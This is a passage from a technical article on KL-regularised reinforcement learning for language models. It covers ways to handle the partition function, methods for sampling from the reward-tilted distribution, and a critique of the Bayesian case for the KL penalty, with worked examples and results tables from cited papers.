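The mean reward leaves out the KL term, which is small when β is large because the optimum stays near the reference. At a success rate of 10% and β = 0.1, the mean reward is 0.10 and the soft value is 0.77, so the KL term is 0.67.

With the mean reward, the target log-ratios in this example are 9 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. A policy that met both targets would multiply the probability of correct answers by about 8,100 and that of wrong ones by 0.37, and its probabilities would add up to 811. No policy can do this, so training can only find the closest fit whose probabilities add up to one.

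Xu and colleagues derive that best fit exactly. The formula involves the Lambert W function, the inverse of w eʷ. They then prove that the same policy maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π || πₜ) − (λ/2β) χ²(π || πₜ)

where χ²(π || πₜ) is the average of (π(y)/πₜ(y) − 1)² over responses drawn from πₜ. This chi-squared penalty grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it strongly discourages making any response many times likelier. Its weight is adaptive because λ depends on the rewards under πₜ. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, λ/β is approximately p(1 − p), which means that the chi-squared penalty remains even when the KL penalty nearly disappears.

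The consequences are largest on hard prompts. At β = 0.1, the exact KL-regularised update raises a success rate of 10% to 99.96% in one round. The mean-reward update raises it only to 75%, and the chi-squared penalty for that change is about twice as large as the KL penalty. Starting from 50%, the mean-reward update reaches 99.7%, so the difference hardly matters.

This caution helps when there are few samples. Suppose training draws 16 responses to the hard prompt. The estimate of log Z is 0 if none succeeds and 7.2 if one does, while the mean reward divided by β moves only from 0 to 0.6. A single success therefore changes the targets for all the wrong answers about 12 times as much when the method estimates Z as when it uses the mean reward. Xu and colleagues prove bounds consistent with this. Estimating Z gives faster progress with unlimited samples, but the mean reward is less sensitive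 to sampling error when successes and samples are both scarce.

The experiments used batches large enough for 16 updates before the policy generated new responses, so the normaliser was more than a baseline. Scores are averages over two years of AIME, a US maths competition.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses | 18.5% | – |
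| GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Mean-reward method | 19.6% | 44.0% |

The mean-reward method was 4.5 times as fast per token as the policy gradient with fresh responses. The version that estimated Z was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β. GSPO scored equally well on the larger model, which suggests that much of the advantage over GRPO comes from stability, which other methods can also provide. The experiments used rewards of 1 or −1 instead of the 1 or 0 in the theory for binary rewards, which has the same effect on the exact KL-regularised update as halving β.

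### Learning it

Another option is to train a network to predict log Z from the prompt. The usual loss is trajectory balance, which comes from generative flow networks, a family of models that learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward:

(log Z_φ(x) + log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β)²

Here Z_φ is the network's prediction, and training adjusts it together with the policy. If the loss is zero for every response, Z_φ must be the true partition function and the policy must be the tilted distribution, because the policy's probabilities sum to one.

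*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied this loss to reasoning, with a small three-layer network for Z_φ and a β of 1/15. On six maths benchmarks, its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1,549 on the programming site Codeforces, compared with 1,403 for PPO and 1,314 for GRPO. Another language model judged FlowRL's solutions to be nearly twice as varied as those of the best alternative.

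FlowRL's target is not exactly the tilted distribution, because Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the response's length to keep gradients from exploding on long responses. If every response had 1,000 tokens, a policy with zero loss would be the tilted distribution at a temperature 1,000 times lower. They also rescale the rewards within each group of responses, so the effective temperature varies from prompt to prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, a very low temperature would still preserve variety, because the tilted distribution approaches the reference policy conditioned on success as the temperature falls.

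It is also doubtful that the learned normaliser produced the gains. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced its output with random numbers, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average maths score was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. They argue that a new network can't learn log Z in the few hundred steps that such training lasts. Another possible explanation follows from the baseline argument above: on fresh responses, a random normaliser mostly adds noise. The network also caused trouble during training. In one FlowRL training log, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, which never happened with GRPO.

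GFlowRL drops the network and averages r/β − log [π_old/π_ref] over the responses in the current group, where π_old is the policy that generated them. This average estimates J(π_old)/β, the evidence lower bound, so its expected value is at most log Z and equals log Z when π_old is optimal. At the first step, when π_old is still the reference, the average is the mean reward divided by β. GFlowRL scored 40.9% on the same benchmarks and remained stable on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge. But GFlowRL also limits extreme errors, and without that limit it scored 37.0%, barely above the version with random numbers, so most of the improvement depended on the limit.

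*Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) uses the learned network to estimate how difficult each prompt is. The reference policy in its loss is the policy that generated the responses. For rewards of 0 and 1, the value of β log Z_φ that best fits the current policy is then the success rate plus β KL(π_old || π). In the paper's experiments, this KL term averaged less than 0.004 throughout training, since the policy changes little between batches. The network therefore learns something close to the success rate, 0.10 in the running example, rather than the true soft value of 0.77. This makes it a poor normaliser for the tilted distribution, but it can estimate difficulty with little computation. The method uses these estimates to choose prompts that the model solves about half the time, and also replays correct answers to prompts whose difficulty the network estimated poorly. Together,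 these changes improved single-attempt accuracy on AIME by up to 40% relative to FlowRL and 29% relative to GRPO.

### Making it exact

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that Z has a known value. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is then

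Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt. At β = 0.1 this is 2,203, and the soft value is 0.770. (The match with the maths example is a coincidence, which arises because p and β are both 0.1 there.) Training can now fit β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] to the quantile minus the soft value, one response at a time. The responses can come from any source, including an old dataset.

Estimating the quantile still requires scoring responses from the reference, but it is much easier than estimating Z. A quantile estimate can't be wrong by more than 1, whereas a single rare reward can change an estimate of Z enormously. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With only one, the estimated quantile is always 0 or 1, yet one response was enough for their best results on a chat dataset whose responses came from a stronger model than the one they were training.

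QRPO's exact formula for the partition function holds for the quantile reward, not the original reward. A response at the 99th percentile gets a quantile reward 0.49 higher than one at the median, whether their original scores differed slightly or enormously. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies its odds relative to the median response by 134. QRPO therefore discards any meaningful information in the size of the original differences. However, the optimal policy for a given β has the same KL divergence from the reference on every prompt, 1.30 nats at β = 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues interpret this policy as an approximation to choosing the best of 1/β + 1 reference responses, or 11 when β = 0.1.

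The formula also fails when many responses tie. Suppose the reference answers correctly 10% of the time, and rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. A wrong answer then scores at least as high as 90% of the reference's responses, so its quantile is 0.9, while a correct answer's is 1. At β = 0.1, the true Z for these quantiles is about 9,500, more than four times the formula's value. For rewards with only a few possible values, the method has to estimate Z directly.

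On a programming task where the reward was the share of test cases passed, QRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL. The results were closer on chat, where QRPO won 50.6% of length-adjusted comparisons with one model, DPO 47.7% and REBEL 46.3%. With another model, trained on a different dataset, QRPO and DPO tied at 38.8%. DPO's implicit reward also increased with response length, even though the reward model used to label the preferences was designed to avoid this. QRPO and REBEL, which used that model's scores directly, showed much less of this bias.

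### Choosing between the routes

The best choice depends mainly on what feedback is available and where the responses come from.

| Treatment of Z | Data for each prompt | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled (DPO) | Two responses and a preference | Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model | No use of single ratings or comparisons across prompts |
| Estimated (A*-PO) | Several scored reference responses, then one new response per update | The reference sometimes succeeds | Sampling in advance, and poor estimates on hard prompts |
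| Replaced by the mean reward (Kimi) | A group of scored responses | Extra caution is acceptable | A different optimum, with slower progress on hard prompts |
| Learned (FlowRL) | A group of scored responses | A new network can learn log Z during a short run | An extra network and unstable gradients |
| Made exact (QRPO) | Any scored response, plus a few scored reference responses | Rewards are effectively continuous | Loss of the original gaps between rewards |

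If a developer has only human preferences, DPO is the natural choice of the five. If the developer has a program that checks answers, the choice depends more on how difficult the prompts are. At a success rate of 50%, there is only a 0.4% chance that all eight of A*-PO's reference responses fail, and the mean-reward update achieves almost as much as the exact one. At 10%, those two methods behave very differently, and the age of the training responses determines how much an error in Z can distort the policy.

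## How can one sample from the tilted distribution?

The formula for the tilted distribution gives the relative probability of any two responses, but not a method for generating one. Korbak and colleagues divide the task into two steps, modelling and inference, using terms from probabilistic programming. Modelling is choosing the target distribution, here by choosing the reference, the reward and the temperature, and inference is producing responses that follow it at least approximately.

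The division helps locate a fault. In the three-response example at β = 1, the target gives A, the worst response, a probability of 0.40. If a trained policy answers A 40% of the time and the developer dislikes this, the target is wrong and more training won't help. If the policy answers A 65% of the time, the target may be fine, but training hasn't reached it. In principle, as Korbak and colleagues say, the choice of target doesn't depend on how anyone will approximate it, but lowering β changes the target and usually makes it harder to reach.

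Inference methods fall into two families. One trains a new policy to imitate the tilted distribution, which takes a lot of computation, but only once. The other keeps the reference model unchanged and does extra computation for each response.

### Training, and the direction of the KL divergence

When applied to the KL-regularised objective, policy-gradient methods such as PPO minimise KL(π || π*). Distributional control, the approach of *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, minimises KL(π* || π). The two objectives have the same solution if the policy can match π* exactly, but otherwise they can give very different policies.

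Suppose a prompt asks for thanks in English or French. The target distribution gives "thank you" and "merci beaucoup" a probability of 0.49 each, and the mixtures "thank beaucoup" and "merci you" 0.01 each. But the policy has to sample its two words independently.

| Policy | "thank you" | "merci beaucoup" | Mixtures | KL(π ‖ π*) | KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
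| Best for KL(π ‖ π*) | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.67 | 2.96 |
| Best for KL(π* ‖ π) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

The policy in the second row almost never produces French, and one that almost never produced English would score equally well. The policy in the third row produces both languages, but also produces nonsense half the time. These behaviours are usually called mode-seeking and mass-covering, respectively. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that mass-covering training spreads probability to sequences absent from the training data, which lets a language model write new sentences. The same effect also produces bad new sentences, such as "Merci you".

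Dymetman's example of three-token strings, whose first and last tokens must match, shows how severe the choice can be. The target π* is the reference conditioned on validity. About 35% of the reference's strings are valid. Collapsing onto a single string at small β brings this close to 100%, but KL(π* || π) rises to about 6.3. The policy in the same class that minimises KL(π* || π) lowers this divergence to 1.02, but only 39% of its strings are valid. Dymetman emphasises how far the collapsed policy is from the target. A developer who needs valid strings might still prefer the collapsed policy, because 61% of the other policy's strings are invalid.

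Minimising KL(π* || π) seems to require samples from π*, which are what we are trying to get. Distributional control avoids this with importance weights. It draws responses from a proposal distribution q, which is initially the reference, and gives each one the weight

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

It then raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its weight, as in supervised training on weighted examples. Leaving out Z only changes the step size. The trained policy replaces q whenever it is closer to the target than q is. By contrast, a policy gradient uses only responses from the current policy, so once the policy has dropped French, there is rarely a French response to reward.

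Distributional control can also impose requirements on the outputs collectively rather than on each text. For example, it can require half of all generated texts to mention a female character. If 10% of the reference's texts mention one, giving each such text a reward of ln 9 (about 2.2) at β = 1 raises the share to 50%. The method finds these reward values automatically from weighted samples of the reference.

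More recently, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applied the mass-covering divergence, KL(π* || π), to reasoning. It approximates this divergence within each group of sampled responses so that training keeps several ways of solving a problem.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the simplest method that is exact. We have already used it to simulate the event "optimal": draw a response from the reference, accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and start again if it fails. The overall acceptance rate is

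Z / exp(r_max/β)

which is 1.749/7.389, or 0.237, in the three-response example at β = 1. An accepted response therefore takes 4.2 draws on average. It takes 10.3 draws at β = 0.5 and 20 at β = 0.1. The cost can't rise above 20 because the reference gives the best response a probability of 0.05, but if that probability were one in a billion, the cost could approach a billion draws.

The method also requires the value of r_max. If the guess is too high, the samples are still exact but take more draws. At β = 0.1, overestimating the maximum by one point requires about 22,000 times as many. If the guess is too low, the acceptance formula gives "probabilities" above 1 for the best responses, and they are sampled less often than they should be. Hard filters avoid this problem because every valid response can be accepted with probability 1.

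### Importance resampling and best-of-n

Importance resampling draws N responses from the reference, gives each the weight exp(r/β), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. It always returns a response and does not require a maximum reward. Z cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. Phan and colleagues study this method under the name soft best-of-N.

With a finite N, the result is only approximate. At β = 1 and N = 2, the three-response example gives

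0.592, 0.325, 0.082

compared with a target of 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. The method approaches the target as N grows, but the necessary N is roughly exponential in KL(π* || π_ref). This is because the divergence is the average of log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses from the target. A typical target response is therefore about exp(KL) times rarer under the reference, and a much smaller pool will probably contain nothing like it. At 10 nats, the divergence that Ziegler and colleagues chose for cheerful text, exp(KL) is about 22,000. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is 50 nats and the figure is 5 × 10²¹.

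With too few samples, soft best-of-N errs by staying too close to the reference. Phan and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the reference never exceeds that of the tilted distribution. In the example with N = 2, its divergence is 0.028 nats, compared with 0.252 nats for the tilted distribution.

They also analyse an estimate of this movement that needs only the normalised weights λ₁ to λ_N:

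D̂ = Σᵢ λᵢ log(N λᵢ)

D̂ is zero when the weights are equal and log N when a single weight dominates. The average of D̂ is at least the true divergence of soft best-of-N from the reference, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15. In the example, the average is 0.065. An earlier bound used only the range of the rewards, and in one test it approached 12 nats however rare the high-reward responses were.

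Ordinary best-of-n takes the highest-reward response from n draws, so it uses the ranking of the responses but not the gaps between their rewards. It is the limit of soft best-of-n as β goes to zero with n fixed. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilted distribution at β = 0.76, which has the same KL divergence from the reference.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
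| Best-of-4 | 0.240 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.945 | 0.464 |
| Tilted, β = 0.76 | 0.302 | 0.401 | 0.297 | 0.994 | 0.464 |

Best-of-4 loses about 0.05 points of reward and diverges from the tilted distribution by only 0.064 nats, but it chooses B far more often.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the two agree exactly, assuming that no two responses have the same reward. Let u be a response's quantile among the reference's responses. The best of n draws has a quantile density of n uⁿ⁻¹, and the tilted distribution has a density proportional to exp(r/β). These match only if

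r = b + β(n − 1) log u

for some ceiling b. In other words, rewards must fall short of b by an exponentially distributed amount with mean β(n − 1). If the mean shortfall is 1, for example, best-of-11 is the tilted distribution at β = 0.1. There is no particular reason for a learned reward to have this shape.

Their other result concerns long responses. Suppose each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, the reward is a sum of local terms, and n = exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens in the response and δ is the budget in nats per token. Then KL(best-of-n || π*) divided by m goes to zero as m grows, although the total divergence can still grow more slowly than m. The required n also becomes impractically large. With δ = 0.1, it is 22,000 for 100 tokens and about 10⁴³ for 1,000. With a practical n such as 16, best-of-n moves at most log n ≈ 2.8 nats from the reference.

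### Markov chains

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm keeps one current response y and repeatedly proposes a replacement y′. It accepts the replacement with probability

min(1, [π*(y′) q(y|y′)] / [π*(y) q(y′|y)])

where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps y for another step. Only a ratio of target probabilities appears, so Z cancels, and the algorithm doesn't need r_max either. In the long run, the responses it visits follow the target.

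If every proposal is a fresh draw from the reference, the acceptance probability is exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β), or 1 if the new reward is higher. In the three-response example at β = 1, a proposed move from C to A is accepted 13.5% of the time. After t steps, the probability of any event is within 0.763ᵗ of its probability under the target, or within 6.7 percentage points after ten steps. Since 0.763 is 1 minus the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, both methods need many proposals for the same targets.

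Small edits may be accepted more often than fresh drafts, but they can trap the chain in one part of the distribution. Suppose the chain in the thank-you example changes one word at a time. To get from "thank you" to "merci beaucoup", it has to pass through a mixture of the two, and it accepts a step to a mixture only 0.01/0.49, or 2%, of the time. From the mixture it returns to "thank you" half the time, so it changes language about once in 100 steps. If the mixtures were a thousand times rarer, someone who watched the chain for an hour might wrongly conclude that the target was entirely English.

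*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) uses Markov chains for controlled text generation, with gradients guiding the proposals. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* trains a policy instead, because such chains can be extremely slow and it is hard to know when one has run long enough.

### Steering partial responses

The methods so far evaluate only complete responses, so they may generate hundreds of tokens for a response that was hopeless after ten. Sequential Monte Carlo generates K responses in parallel and, after each token, copies promising partial responses and drops others.

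Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide this process with a learned "twist" function ψ, which scores partial responses. Each step has three parts:

1. Extend every partial response by one token, drawn from a proposal q.
2. Give it the weight [π_ref(token|prefix)/q(token|prefix)] × [ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix)].
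3. Draw K partial responses from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

At the last token, the true factor exp(r/β) replaces the twist. Mistakes in the twists therefore make the method less efficient but don't change what it converges to as K grows.

The ideal twist is the prefix value Z(s) from the previous section. In that section's maths problem, about two of every ten partial responses start with "Let", but each of these has 16 times the weight of a response that starts differently. After resampling, about eight of the ten start with "Let", which matches the optimal probability of 0.80.

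Zhao and colleagues train the twists by raising their values on prefixes of (approximate) target samples and lowering them on prefixes to which the current twists give high weight. This minimises a mass-covering divergence at each prefix length. They chose a mass-covering divergence because mode-seeking twists might lead the sampler to discard early a prefix that would have ended well.

They tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with the target restricted to stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story. Importance resampling from the reference usually found none with the sample sizes they tried. Sequential Monte Carlo with the reference as the proposal eventually gave nearly exact samples, but using the twists to choose the tokens needed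 orders of magnitude fewer samples. When the twists chose the tokens, copying and dropping responses made no further difference.

Choosing tokens this way requires the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Hwang and colleagues designed Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC) for models available only through an interface that returns text. The company's model proposes every action. A small open model, trained on earlier attempts, predicts the future reward from each situation, and these predictions determine which of 15 parallel attempts to copy or drop. The table gives the score of the best attempt, averaged over three runs. It includes results on TextCraft, a crafting game.

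| Environment | Model | One attempt | Best of 15 | AMC with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| Online shopping | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Science experiments | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| Crafting | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

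Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from choosing among 15 attempts. AMC usually improves on best-of-15, and did so in all three environments with a small open model. The exception is GPT-5.1 on the crafting game. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the value model learned little because GPT-5.1's attempts were too short and too uniformly good, and that AMC therefore dropped some attempts that would have succeeded.

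In the science environment, AMC with a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed the same model trained with GRPO once it used 25 attempts. AMC ran on two desktop graphics cards, whereas GRPO needed a server with eight data-centre GPUs. However, AMC has to run its parallel attempts on every new task.

These scores don't show that AMC samples from π*. Selecting the best attempt at the end makes the output distribution differ from π*. The value model also learns the average future reward instead of the soft value. Hwang and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for simpler training, and in their tests the value model did well compared with the alternative that takes more compute.

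### When is it feasible at all?

No sampling method can be fast for every reward. Suppose the reference distribution generates 100 random true-or-false values, and the reward is 1 if they satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. If the formula has a solution and β is small enough, nearly every sample from the tilted distribution is a solution. A sampler that was fast for every reward would therefore also solve Boolean satisfiability quickly, which is a famously hard problem.

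Moitra and colleagues partly characterise which rewards make sampling easy or hard for diffusion models, which generate images and other continuous data by removing noise. For rewards that are convex (curving upwards, like a bowl) and depend on only k directions in the data, they give a sampler whose running time is polynomial in the dimension of the data and exponential only in k. The sampler bounds the reward from above with a combination of linear functions, samples from the corresponding linear tilts, which earlier work had shown to be easy, and corrects the result by rejection sampling.

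Curvature in the opposite direction can make the problem intractable. Their earlier work proved this for a reward equal to minus the square of a single weighted sum, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Such a reward is highest where the terms of the sum cancel, and finding those points resembles the classic hard problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. The theorems don't apply directly to language models, whose outputs are discrete, but they show that the difficulty depends on the shape of the reward as well as on the distance between target and reference.

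### Checking the samples

A sampler can fail without any visible sign. If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, eight draws from it, as in A*-PO's first stage, will all fail 43% of the time. Soft best-of-N then gives the draws equal weights and D̂ is zero, although at β = 0.1 the target is 2.30 nats from the reference. A low D̂ may therefore mean either that the target is close to the reference or that the sampler missed the responses the target favours.

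Zhao and colleagues check samplers by trapping log Z between two bounds. For importance resampling, the lower bound is the average of A*-PO's estimate of log Z (the log of the mean exponentiated reward) over sets of N draws from the reference. It lies below log Z because the logarithm is concave. For the upper bound, one of the N responses has to be an exact sample from the target, and the others come from the reference as before. In the three-response example at β = 1, the bounds are:

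| N | Lower bound | True log Z | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.559 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.559 | 0.707 |

The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the target, so a small gap guarantees good samples. With N = 2, the gap is 0.281 and the sum is 0.208. Zhao and colleagues derived a corresponding upper bound for sequential Monte Carlo, which appears to have been new.

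The exact sample is hard to obtain. Rejection sampling can provide one if the maximum reward is known and the target isn't too rare. When the target is a true posterior given some later text, a developer can let the model write, for example, 25 tokens and treat the last 10 as the observation. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the posterior given that ending. This method doesn't work for a typical learned reward. If the reward's best responses are also very rare, the developer may have only the lower bound, and can't tell from it what the sampler has missed.

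One can also use a good estimate of log Z to measure how far a trained policy is from the target, because KL(π || π*) equals log Z − J(π)/β and samples from the policy are enough to estimate J(π). Estimating KL(π* || π) requires samples from the target. Zhao and colleagues compared PPO, distributional policy gradient (DPG, the algorithm that distributional control adapts) and a sampler that chose tokens with their contrastively trained twists. Each table cell gives KL(π || π*) first and KL(π* || π) second, in nats.

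| Task | PPO | DPG | Twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.09, 1.12 | 1.11, 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04, 0.87 | 0.72, 0.57 | 0.55, 0.47 |
| Text leading to a given ending | 19.37, 14.07 | 13.27, 4.90 | 23.93, 8.87 |

The results for the toxic stories match the theory: PPO did best in the direction of the divergence that it minimises and worst in the other. On the other two tasks, DPG had a lower average divergence than PPO in both directions, though PPO's figures for the reviews are uncertain by 0.2 to 0.3 nats. In the task with given endings, DPG trained on exact target samples from the 25-token trick, while PPO learned only from its own samples. Evidently, the quality of the training samples can matter more than the direction of the divergence. But the models were tiny and the stories and reviews were short, so the ranking may not hold for a large model trained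 on long responses.

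## Does the Bayesian reading justify the KL penalty?

The algebra shows that we should train a policy with a KL penalty if we want it to follow the tilted distribution, but not why we should want that distribution. Korbak and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that maximising reward alone ruins a language model even when the reward is perfect, and that KL-regularised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

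### Collapse under a perfect reward

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only the response with the highest reward, or several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that poor exploration doesn't cause it, since the optimal policy would be the same even if a developer could try every possible text. They cite reports of less fluent, less varied text after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and several other tasks.

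Their argument doesn't fully explain such reports. In an example adapted from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many texts earn the full reward, so a policy could be both optimal and extremely varied. The trained model instead mentioned Paris as often as possible. The objective allowed this collapse but didn't require it, so the training process must be part of the cause.

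A person who asks for a translation may also want only the best one. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. For example, sampling many answers to a question and taking the most common one can work better. These are good reasons to keep a distribution over responses, but they don't show that it should be the tilted one.

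### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues' second argument takes its form from neuropsychology. If one injury impairs speech but not memory, and another impairs memory but not speech, the two abilities probably depend on different things. Korbak and colleagues observe that reward maximisation without divergence minimisation leads to degeneration, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well, as in distributional control, which minimises KL(π* || π). They infer that KL-regularised training succeeds because of divergence minimisation, not reward maximisation.

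The comparison shows only that developers can do without reinforcement learning as an algorithm. They still need the information in the reward, because distributional control also uses a reward, or something equivalent, to define its target. If we remove the reward and keep the penalty, the optimal policy is the reference policy, so training achieves nothing.

Minimising a divergence also doesn't prevent collapse unless the target distribution is itself varied. In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the tilted distribution at β = 0.01 gives C all but about 2 parts in 10⁴³ of the probability. A method that matched this target perfectly would answer C virtually every time.

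Such a target needn't involve a reference policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward of each sampled outcome by the outcome's current probability. If the gradient calculation treats that divisor as a constant, the update increases

Σ_y r(y) log π(y)

which is highest when probability is proportional to reward. A, B and C would get probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The paper keeps a KL penalty as a way of staying near a pretrained model, but no longer needs it to prevent collapse.

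Without the reference, this target would be poor for open-ended text, because a string of gibberish containing "Paris" would be as likely as a good sentence. The reference supplies information about language that the reward leaves out. This is a strong practical reason for the penalty, whether or not we regard the result as a posterior.

### Is variety worth having?

In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects his forum comments, Korbak replies to critics of the argument. One critic considers staying close to the original distribution a hack. The critic argues that the best action usually isn't random, so a developer should write down what matters, including variety if it matters, and optimise that. The critic still considers the penalty useful during training, because it keeps the policy exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

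A small example supports the critic's point about variety. Suppose exactly one of two methods will solve a problem, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and the model gets two attempts. If it always uses the likelier method, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it chooses at random each time, using the first method with probability 0.6, it succeeds 76% of the time, which is the best that two independent attempts can do. Randomness helps here only because the attempts are independent. If the second attempt could take the first into account, the model could switch methods and always succeed.

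The KL penalty already rewards variety through the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is. Jaques and colleagues made this explicit in their work on dialogue. But entropy counts "Yes." and "Yes!" as different responses, just as it counts two different proofs as different. A developer who wants ten different ideas would do better to score the ten responses together.

Korbak gives two replies. The first is that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, so training only has to adjust it and the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text. The second is that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly and should keep some weight on a prior. Both defend the penalty as protection against errors in the reward, which is different from arguing that the policy collapses without the penalty even when the reward is perfect. The defence depends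 on how good the prior is. Korbak accepts that if the model is a decision-maker and language training was only a way to build it, staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value.

The case for the Bayesian reading is strongest when the model's job is prediction. Suppose a pretrained model continues weather reports with "rain" 70% of the time and "sun" 30%, and these are the true frequencies. A policy that always chose the best guess would write "rain" every time and lose the information that sun has a 30% chance. If the reward measures only politeness and the two continuations are equally polite, the tilted distribution keeps the 70–30 split at any β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops the broader idea of making a predictor useful by conditioning it on suitable observations, while leaving its other predictions intact.

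That justification is demanding because, if the reward is the log-probability of some event, the tilted distribution is the exact conditional only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it is the distribution after ten independent observations of the event. A response that a judge always approves of then gains a factor of 1,024, instead of 2, over one that the judge approves of half the time. Errors in the reward grow in the same way. If a reward model mistakenly scores "sun" 0.1 points higher than "rain", the probability of "sun" rises from 30% to 54% at β = 0.1.

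### Can the penalty itself preserve diversity?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target is usually narrow at the settings developers use. One reason is that reward gaps have an exponential effect, which is extreme when β is small. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularisation, scoring two equally good poems 0.80 and 0.79 multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by about 22,000.

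*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the formula for the tilted distribution, that the policy can't collapse. It proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the KL-regularised optimum does too. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be so small that the policy still collapses in practice. With β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1, the tilt divides the odds of the lower-scoring response relative to the higher-scoring one by about 10⁴³.

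The difficulty is that the tilt preserves the reference's probability ratio between any two responses with equal rewards, however small β is. Suppose the reference solves a maths problem by a common method 9.9% of the time and by a rare one 0.1% of the time, and fails otherwise. Correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference | Tilted distribution | With the correction below |
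|---|---|---|---|
| Common method | 9.9% | 98.96% | 49.99% |
| Rare method | 0.1% | 1.00% | 49.99% |
| Wrong answer | 90.0% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The common method remains 99 times as likely as the rare one. GX-Chen and colleagues think this concentration follows naturally from matching the target correctly, not from a quirk of the optimiser.

"Collapse" is too strong a word for the equal-reward case, though. The rare method is ten times as likely as it was under the reference, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 attempts rises from 3% to 27%. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution never makes a correct response less likely, so it can't reduce the chance of solving a problem in several attempts. Yet Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *The Choice of Divergence* that training with verifiable rewards often does reduce that chance, even as single-attempt accuracy improves.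 The target can't be the cause in that setting, and noisy training and networks that can't represent the target are more likely causes. Dymetman, whose three-token example showed the second of these, notes the irony that KL control is supposed to prevent a model from forgetting, but in that case can push it towards a policy that has lost most of the reference's diversity.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. Two responses have equal probability under the tilted distribution when

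r(y₁) + β log π_ref(y₁) = r(y₂) + β log π_ref(y₂)

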